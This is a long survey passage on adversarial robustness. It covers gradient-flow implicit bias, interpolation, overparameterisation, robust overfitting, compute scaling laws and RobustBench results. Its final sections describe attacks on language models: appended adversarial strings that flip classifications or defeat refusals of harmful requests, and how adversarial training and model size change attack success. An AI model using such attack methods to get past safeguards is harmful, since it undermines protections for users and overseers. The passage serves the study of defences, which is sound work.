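*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks with both layers trained. Training uses the logistic or exponential loss and follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With these losses, the weights keep growing after the network has classified every training example correctly, but their direction converges.

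Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, proved that this direction satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its label. In a linear classifier, the smallest such weights also give the widest margin around the training points, but in a two-layer network they can give a narrow one.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) shows this for data in k clusters. Each cluster has one label, and the cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to each other. One example is d = 10,000 with 100 very tight clusters, 50 for each label, whose centres are exactly perpendicular. The centres have length 100 and are 141 apart, so no classifier can protect all of them against changes longer than 70.7.

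At least three kinds of network give every centre μⱼ a score of exactly +1 or −1, as its label requires:

| Neurons | Input to each ReLU | Total squared weights | Shortest change that flips a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per cluster, with a bias | 2μⱼ·x/d − 1 | 200 | 70.7 |
| One per cluster, no bias | μⱼ·x/d | 2 | 14.0 |
| One per class, no bias | sum of μⱼ·x/d over the class | 0.28 | 10.0 |

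Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a constant and dividing its outgoing weight by the same constant leaves the function unchanged. The table therefore uses the scaling with the smallest total.

In the first network, the bias of −1 keeps each neuron well below its threshold on every other cluster. An adversary has to move an input halfway to another centre before any other neuron responds. But this bias accounts for nearly all of the network's large weights. Inputs have length 100, so a weight vector of length 0.02 can produce a value of 2, whereas the input doesn't scale the bias, which must have size 1 to lower the value by 1.

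Without biases, each input lies exactly on the threshold of all the other neurons. A small step towards all 50 centres of the opposite class switches on 50 neurons, and their small outputs add up. The network with one neuron per class has the smallest parameter norm and is the most fragile, because the adversary can also reduce the output of the neuron for the input's own class by moving away from all 50 of that class's centres.

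Frei and colleagues prove that every network satisfying the first-order conditions has this weakness. Such a network classifies new inputs correctly with high probability, but a change of order √(d/k) flips its prediction on almost all of them if each label has a substantial share of the clusters. The change always points along the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. The same perturbation, up to its sign, therefore works on nearly every input and against every network that gradient flow might reach. On the same data, a two-layer network with one neuron per cluster, each with a bias term, withstands changes of size √d/8.

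The theorem holds for any width, so making the network larger does not help. The data do allow a robust classifier if the clusters are tight, because copying the label of the nearest training point then withstands changes of order √d.

Vardi and colleagues had proved the same scaling for the training points when those points are nearly perpendicular. They also trained networks with 100 to 8,000 neurons on as many random points as the data had dimensions. The shortest shared perturbation that flipped the classification of all the points with the smallest margins was almost the same length at every width.

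The gap between √d and √(d/k) mostly disappears when there are few clusters. The theorem also requires d to exceed about 1.4 million for even two clusters if the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, although it allows many more clusters when they are tight.

### A different activation or finer labels can reverse the result

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the clustered data but change the activation function. A neuron with weights w outputs ReLU(w·x)^q divided by ‖w‖^(q−1), which is an ordinary ReLU when q = 1. For inputs of length 1, this multiplies the ReLU's output by the (q−1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x, so a neuron responds weakly to inputs far from the direction of w.

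The change affects which directions the neurons learn. If the starting weights are tiny, neurons first change direction and only later grow in size. With an ordinary ReLU, every training point that activates a neuron pulls on it equally, so the neuron turns towards the average of its class. With q of at least 3, the points closest to the neuron in angle pull much harder, so it tends to align with a single cluster.

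In the example with 100 clusters, a change of length 14 can raise the response of 50 opposing neurons to 0.02 each. With ordinary ReLUs, these responses add up to 1, enough to cancel the correct score. With q = 3, each response is cubed, so the total is only 0.0004. The shortest change that fools the network again has length 70.7, the largest possible.

Min and Vidal prove that a hand-built classifier with one such neuron per cluster is robust. They conjecture that training reaches this classifier, and support the conjecture with a partial analysis of the early rotation and experiments with 10 clusters in 1,000 dimensions. Their activation also made networks more robust when classifying MNIST digits as odd or even, a task in which each digit resembles a cluster.

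The other half of their conjecture was that ordinary ReLU networks learn class averages. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Feature Averaging* for perpendicular clusters, small starting weights and a fixed second layer. They also show that finer labels can remove the problem, so robustness in this setting depends more on what the labels distinguish than on the number of neurons. If the network is trained to identify the cluster, and the classifier then converts the cluster into a class, the result withstands changes of order √d even with ordinary ReLUs.

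### Fitting noisy labels leaves spikes within reach

The cluster theorems concern clean labels and one training rule. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) considers every method that fits noisy labels exactly or almost exactly, whatever its size or architecture.

The task is to estimate a smooth function f* from n noisy values at points spread over a d-dimensional cube. The error at x is the largest squared difference between the estimate at any point within distance r and the true value f*(x). For the best unrestricted method, the worst-case error over functions with smoothness β is of order

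r^(2·min(1,β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

If the estimate must instead pass within δ of every training label, the error has an extra term. This term is the average over x of the largest (|noise| − δ)² among the training points within r of x whose noise exceeds δ in absolute value. It arises because an adversary can move the input onto the training point with the largest noise, where the estimate must reproduce that noise to within δ.

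Without an adversary, exact fitting can be harmless. One can take a good smooth estimate and change its value only at the n training points. These points have no volume, so the ordinary error stays the same. Under attack, the harm depends on nr^d, which is proportional to the expected number of training points within reach:

- When nr^d is small, the extra error is of order nr^d.
- When nr^d is about 1, the error no longer shrinks as n grows.
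- When nr^d is much larger than log n, the error grows like log(nr^d), and always predicting zero eventually does better.

More data therefore makes an exact fit less robust at a fixed r, because more noisy points lie within distance r of a given input. Fitting each label only to within a sufficiently large multiple of √(log n) avoids this problem.

Peng and Yang illustrate this with 80 points between −2 and 2 and a noise variance of 0.5. A change of up to 0.05 in either direction reaches about two training points on average. For one target function, the median errors were:

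| Method | Distance from training labels | Error without attack | Error with changes up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | Unrestricted | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, altered at the training points | At most 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with a singular kernel | 0 | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Two-layer ReLU network with the smallest weights | 0 | 0.823 | 2.639 |

Peng and Yang conclude that overparameterised networks that fit all their data can't be optimally robust. This follows under their assumptions, but the mechanism is much weaker for high-dimensional inputs spread over a cube. In the 784-dimensional unit cube, a random point is typically about 10 away from the nearest of 60,000 others, so perturbations of ordinary size would not reach the spikes around training points. Real images lie closer together, and nobody has measured how often the mechanism affects them.

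Robust error is also distinct from the Lipschitz constant in this theory. The altered estimate has infinitely steep spikes, yet no other exact fit achieves a better rate for robust error. A small Lipschitz constant would require wider, gentler spikes, which can be within reach of more inputs.

Zhang and colleagues find that robustness requires stronger smoothing in classification than in regression. With β = 1 and a budget of 0.01, their classification method averages over regions about 0.1 wide, compared with about 0.01 in regression, ignoring constants. They also identify budgets at which no method can have both the best ordinary error rate and the best robust error rate.

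### Exact fitting can hurt without noise

This kind of harm can occur without label noise. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Tifrea and colleagues, 2021) shows that in high-dimensional linear regression and classification, avoiding an exact fit, for example by penalizing large weights, lowers the robust error.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose y = θ·x, where θ has length 1 and the d coordinates of x are independent standard normal variables, and there are n = d/2 training examples. The exact fit with the smallest weights recovers only the part of θ that lies in the span of the training inputs. This part has about half of θ's squared length, so the fit's ordinary squared error is about 0.5. If an adversary can perturb x by up to ½ in ℓ2 norm, the error rises to about 1.02, slightly worse than the error of 1 from always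 predicting zero.

Halving all the weights raises the ordinary error to 0.63 but lowers the error under attack to 0.88. Shrinking the weights by a small fraction s adds a term of order s² to the ordinary squared error, while the adversary's influence falls by an amount proportional to s. A little shrinkage therefore always lowers the error under attack here. If n exceeds d, the exact fit recovers θ, and shrinkage no longer helps against an adversary with a small budget.

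### More features can hurt adversarial training

Most of the results so far concern training on unperturbed inputs. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) instead studies random-features models whose second layer minimises the worst-case squared error on the training set, and derives an exact formula for their robust error. The formula applies to Gaussian inputs and a linear true function whose weight vector has length 1, as n, d and p grow in proportion. Simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 matched it closely.

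With almost no adversary, the error peaks when the number of features p equals the number of training examples n, and it is lowest for extremely large models. But when n is three times the input dimension, the labels are clean and the adversary has an ℓ2 budget of up to 0.5, the robust error is lowest at a finite p somewhat above n and rises as more features are added. In one setting with a budget of 0.1 and 100 or 1,000 examples per dimension, the error rose over the whole range of p.

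At budgets of 1 or more, the error first rises with p, peaks above p = n and then falls. Larger models can therefore do better than medium-sized ones, but at every size the trained model does worse than one that always predicts zero.

This last result points to overfitting. The model could represent the zero function if all its second-layer weights were zero. Training produced other weights because they had a lower worst-case error on the training inputs, but that advantage didn't carry over to new inputs. Extra random features provide more ways to lower the worst-case error around the n training points in particular.

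### Width, depth and starting weights

Width and depth both add parameters but can affect robustness differently. Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in Deep Learning*, found that width reduces robustness in underparameterised networks and improves it in overparameterised ones. When weights stay close to their starting values, depth improves robustness under LeCun initialisation, where the weights into a unit with k inputs have a variance of 1/k, but reduces it under He initialisation, where the variance is 2/k.

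Part of the reason is how the network is initialised. With He initialisation, the gradient of a ReLU network keeps about the same length at any depth. With LeCun initialisation, each layer halves the gradient's expected squared length, so ten extra layers shorten the gradient about 32-fold. But the network's output scores shrink by the same factor, so a shorter gradient alone doesn't move the decision boundary further from the inputs.

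As Bombari and colleagues point out, Zhu and colleagues measure average robustness, or how much the output changes under random perturbations. Improving average robustness doesn't guarantee robustness to the worst perturbation.

### When more parameters help

Extra parameters help when training with them produces a smoother fit, as in the NTK model with an even activation. They have no effect when training produces the same fragile function at every width, and they can do harm when they let the model fit its training set in ways that fail on new inputs.

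| Training rule | Setting | Effect of more parameters on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact least squares, NTK with even activation (Bombari and colleagues) | n at most of order d | Helps: the upper bound on sensitivity falls like √(nd/p) |
| Exact least squares, random features (Bombari and colleagues) | Noisy labels, activation with nonzero average slope | Never enough for robustness |
| Gradient flow on two-layer ReLU networks (Frei and colleagues) | Many nearly perpendicular clusters | None: fragile at every width |
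| Any rule that fits noisy labels exactly (Peng and Yang) | Training points within the adversary's reach | Can't remove the damage |
| Adversarial training of random features (Hassani and Javanmard) | Linear target, Gaussian inputs | Often harms, depending on budget, noise and n/d |

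## What happens when robustly trained models are made larger?

Under adversarial training, larger image classifiers usually become more robust, but progress is slow and much of it has come from extra training images. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, maintain a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. They test entries with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lower a model's score if someone finds a stronger attack on it. In spring 2026, the best models in their downloadable collection had these scores:

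| Dataset | Budget | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.6% | 59.7% |

Ordinarily trained networks score 0% under the same attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The 73.7% record dates from 2024, and RobustBench still ranked it first in April 2026. RobustBench leaves out some published models, so the best result overall may be higher.

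### The sizes that the law predicts

In an early experiment on model size and robustness, Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny convolutional network for MNIST and kept doubling its size. The smallest version had two filters in the first layer, four in the second and 64 units in a fully connected layer. They trained each version on ordinary digits, on digits perturbed by a one-step attack, and on digits perturbed by projected gradient descent, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

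When trained against projected gradient descent, the smallest networks gave every digit the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate. The loss on attacked digits fell steadily as networks got larger. But size didn't make up for a weak training attack. Networks trained on the one-step attack at this budget learned to recognise its narrow set of perturbations and had no robustness to projected gradient descent.

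Bubeck and Sellke compare these results with the law of robustness in a discussion they call highly speculative. They read the published curve as showing that robust accuracy jumps from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, then rises slowly to about 95% at 3 million.

For MNIST, the law requires nd = 47 million parameters for a smooth fit. But digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, so Bubeck and Sellke replace d with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which lowers the requirement to between about 1 million and 10 million parameters. They cite estimates of MNIST's effective dimension slightly above 10, but allow for higher values because data confined to a small region can behave, for isoperimetry, as if it had more dimensions.

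They consider this prediction far more accurate than the classical rule of one parameter per training example, but that depends on which part of the curve one uses. The jump occurs at 200,000 parameters, which is about 3 times the classical figure of 60,000 and about a fifth of the law's lowest estimate, so it doesn't favour either. Accuracy reached 95% at 3 million parameters, which is within the law's range and 50 times the classical figure.

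The jump may also have little to do with the law. The law's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant falls gradually as the number of parameters p grows, in proportion to 1/√p, with no threshold. The small networks scored 10% because training had collapsed, leaving them to give the same answer for all ten digits.

Bubeck and Sellke point out several other mismatches:

- The law uses the ℓ2 norm, while the experiment used ℓ∞. They expect a similar law to hold for ℓ∞.
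- The law needs noisy labels, and MNIST's are nearly clean. They treat the couple of percent of digits that good models get wrong as the noise.
- The law relates training error to the Lipschitz constant, while the experiment measured robust accuracy on test images. They assume that a low robust test error implies a low training error and a small Lipschitz constant.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, because the linear classifier for two Gaussian clouds was almost perfectly robust on new inputs without fitting the flipped labels.

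For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assume that n is 14 million and that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below the roughly 200,000 input dimensions. Under the law, a robust model would then need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Robustly trained ImageNet networks had 10⁸ to 10⁹ at the time, so they suggest that good robust models may not exist yet because networks are too small.

This estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. The paper also cites an effective dimension of about 40 for ImageNet, which would give only 560 million parameters. The standard ImageNet benchmark has about 1.28 million training images, not 14 million, which lowers either figure by a factor of 11. Depending on these choices, the estimate ranges from about 50 million to 100 billion parameters.

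Recent networks fall inside that range. The top ImageNet entry on RobustBench is a Swin-L, a vision transformer with about 200 million parameters. The LipNeXt networks of 2026 are five to ten times larger, and they improved on earlier Lipschitz networks, but without a sudden jump. Neither result confirms or refutes the prediction without a better measurement of effective dimension.

### Training for too long

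An adversarially trained network can lose robustness while its training loss is still falling. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, called this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust test error reached its lowest point shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of each training step), then rose for the rest of training. They found the same pattern on four datasets:

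| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that does best on held-out images. The basic method of Mądry and colleagues reached a robust error of 42.3% on CIFAR-10 with early stopping. TRADES, a newer method that had seemed a substantial advance, had reported 43.4% with the same architecture and attack. Much of the apparent progress since 2017 had therefore come from early stopping.

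Using the test images to choose when to stop training would make the results look too good, but using a separate set of 1,000 images worked almost as well. Training to the end with penalties on large weights, masking parts of images or blending pairs of images each gave worse results than early stopping. Only combining early stopping with extra unlabelled images did clearly better, with a robust error of 40.2%.

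Bubeck and Sellke regard these results as support for their theory, since the law doesn't constrain a model whose training stops when its error reaches the noise level. The connection is plausible but loose, because Rice and colleagues stopped training when held-out robust error was lowest and never measured a noise level.

In their experiments with wider networks, Rice and colleagues found a large gap between the best and final robust errors however wide the network was. This result fits the law less well, because a large enough network can fit noise smoothly, so one might expect the damage from long training to disappear as networks grow. The networks may have been too small for a smooth fit, or training may not have found one. Both errors did eventually fall with width, so larger networks were still better overall.

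*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) reports that, beyond a certain width, robust accuracy on test images stopped improving while robust accuracy on training images kept rising towards 100%. More training data continued to help.

Generated images largely remove the problem. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) describes CIFAR-10 networks trained for 400 epochs (passes through a training set). Without generated images, the networks performed best before epoch 90. With 20 million of them, the networks performed best at the end, and early stopping made little difference. This suggests that the problem comes from a shortage of data, but it is also compatible with the law, since a network can't easily memorise the noise in 20 million images.

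### How robustness grows with compute

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the network size (from 36 million to 266 million parameters), the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether the training data included a million generated images. They then grouped the networks by training compute and fitted a curve to the best robust accuracy in each group.

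Robust accuracy grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.01, so ten times as much compute multiplies it by 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to compute. The fit covers only a hundredfold range of compute and the training methods tested, so it describes how much those methods gain from more compute, not a limit on robustness.

How much a larger network helped depended on whether the training data included generated images. Without them, results varied widely with the choice of loss and with whether the final network used weights averaged over training. Adding the images made these choices matter less and network size matter more.

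Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied size and data separately. They trained eight network sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. The networks saw nearly every image only once, so a larger n always meant new images. One of their fitted formulas for the loss is

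loss = A/p^α + B/n^β + E,

where B and E depend on image quality. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data.

The best use of a compute budget was to increase both p and n roughly in proportion to the square root of compute. The law of robustness also makes p proportional to n when d and the Lipschitz constant are fixed. But the same balance works best for language models trained without an adversary, so this agreement is not evidence for the law.

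Following the formula, Bartoldson and colleagues trained the network that holds the 73.7% record. It has about 365 million parameters, judging from the sizes of shallower networks in the same family, and its training data included 300 million different generated images. That is about one parameter per image, far below nd even if the effective dimension is only 15. This is consistent with the law if the network doesn't fit the noise in its data, which may be the case because it saw most of those images only once or twice.

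Extrapolating the formula gives a limit of about 90% robust accuracy, even with perfect generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for the record network. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, and a better training method could change the curve, but the estimate suggests that scaling up the 2024 method alone won't solve the problem.

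### Separating parameters, data and compute

RobustBench lists several pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that used the same general method at two sizes. Together they give a rough idea of how much each ingredient contributes at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Training images | Robust accuracy, 36 million parameters | Robust accuracy, 267 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | Not listed | 57.1% |
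| With extra photographs | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| With generated images (2021) | 63.4% | 66.1% |
| With images from a better generator (2023) | 67.3% | 70.7% |

Using more than seven times as many parameters raises accuracy by about 3 points in each complete row. At 267 million parameters, going from CIFAR-10 alone to the best generated images raises it by 13.6 points, but the rows also differ in other training details, so not all of that gain comes from the data. Increasing the size further can help very little. In another comparison that used generated images, going from 70 to 106 layers raised robust accuracy only from 64.2% to 64.6%.

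Bartoldson and colleagues give the clearest comparison at equal compute. Their network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6%, while the previous record holder, with 267 million, had reached 70.7% using the same amount of training compute. The smaller network did better because it left more compute for training on additional data. They also estimate that a network half the ideal size can compensate by training on more images, which takes only about 10% more compute overall.

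Size seems to matter more on ImageNet. One family of convolutional networks in the collection improved from 49.5% to 57.7% as it grew from about 30 million to about 200 million parameters, though only 1.6 points of that gain came after about 90 million. Larger experiments require a lot of compute because adversarial training has to attack every batch of images, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) identifies this compute requirement as the main obstacle to scaling up.

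These results fit the theory of sample complexity better than the explanation that the models simply had too few parameters. The gains don't test whether the extra data required grows like √d, where d is the input dimension, because all the CIFAR-10 networks had inputs of the same size.

### Perturbed images that people also get wrong

To investigate why their formula levels off near 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team labelled the perturbed versions and then the originals. Their accuracy averaged 25 percentage points lower on the perturbed versions. If people would label all the other perturbed images correctly, average human accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, close to the fitted limit.

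They also asked GPT-4 to label the perturbed images. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, and the perturbed image often clearly showed the wrong kind of object. The rest were too ambiguous to recognise.

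Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate from 90.5% to 96.5%. Part of the network's robust error therefore comes from the definition of robust accuracy, under which the original label counts as correct even when the picture no longer shows that object. The network still trails the human estimate by about 17 points.

The agreement between the fitted limit and the human estimate may be partly a coincidence. The study had only three human labellers, and the attack targeted the network rather than the labellers, so 90.5% isn't a measure of human robust accuracy. The number of invalid images also depends on which network the attack targets. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that images made to fool robust networks are more likely to fool people. A more robust network could therefore produce more invalid images, in which case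 the set of 727 images would need updating.

The result complicates the earlier claim that CIFAR-10 classes are far apart in ℓ∞. Bhagoji and colleagues measured distances between images in a finite sample, but an attack can create a convincing picture of another class that no sample contains. If such pictures really belong to the other class, the lowest possible robust error R* at 8/255 is above zero, and increasing model capacity cannot reduce robust error below R*.

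### Language models with and without adversarial training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). Most tasks were yes-or-no classifications, such as whether an email is spam, because they make success easy to define. The attacks added a short string to the input, and the researchers counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

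Without adversarial training, increasing model size improved robustness on some tasks but not others. When Pythia models judged whether film reviews were positive, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Results for Qwen2.5 were similarly mixed.

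Larger Qwen2.5 chat models were consistently better at refusing harmful requests under attack. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the models' earlier safety training, which larger models may learn from more efficiently.

Their own adversarial training worked at every size. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute overall, because each example takes more compute to process. Size can't reduce the amount of data needed in the Gaussian-cloud model, where the learner starts without the extensive knowledge of a pretrained language model.

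Larger models were also more robust when the added string appeared in a slightly different place than in training. When the string appeared at the beginning of the input instead of the end, adversarial training didn't reliably protect any of them.

Howe and colleagues also found that, at every model size, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate without doubling its own compute. This advantage shrank as models grew, so if the trend continues, defence could eventually take less compute than attack. That is a long extrapolation from models of at most 12 billion parameters, one training method and a few attacks. Today's frontier models are much more capable, and their developers usually combine several defences.

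Models can also use more compute while answering, for instance by reasoning for longer. Howe and colleagues cite evidence that this reliably improves robustness. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports a more conditional benefit, based mostly on smaller models that process both images and text. Extra compute that improves answers to ordinary inputs doesn't necessarily help with attacked ones, but it can help a great deal if the model has already learned to apply its security rules to such inputs, for instance through adversarial training. The paper also cites work in which more reasoning increased the risk, either because attackers could see the reasoning or because the model acted autonomously.

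### Why the theorems transfer only loosely to text

The theorems in earlier sections limit the adversary to changes of size at most ε, assuming that small changes usually preserve the true label. Text has no comparable scale. Replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while adding ten meaningless tokens (words or fragments of words) to the end may change nothing for a human reader. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token strings, and no standard norm separates the harmless from the harmful ones.

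A language model converts each token into a vector, so one can measure distances between vectors and define a Lipschitz constant. But swapping one token for another moves the input the full distance between their vectors, and most points in between correspond to no text. A safe radius smaller than that distance doesn't protect against the swap. Rounding, which protected binary pixels, doesn't help here, because an adversary who can choose whole tokens can always move the input the full distance.

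Of the theorems, the error-region bound that counts how many coordinates an adversary changes is the closest match to attacks on language models. Its √d version assumes independent coordinates, but the words in a sentence depend strongly on each other, and it is unclear whether prompts satisfy any similar form of concentration. The bound also assumes a fixed input length, while many attacks on language models add text.

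Robustness is also harder to measure for open-ended answers, because they have no single correct label. Howe and colleagues had another language model judge whether a response complied with a harmful request, so the measured robustness depends partly on the judge. The noise level σ² in the law of robustness is hard to define too. When many answers are acceptable, variation between them isn't necessarily noise, and a model that reproduces one hasn't necessarily memorised an error.
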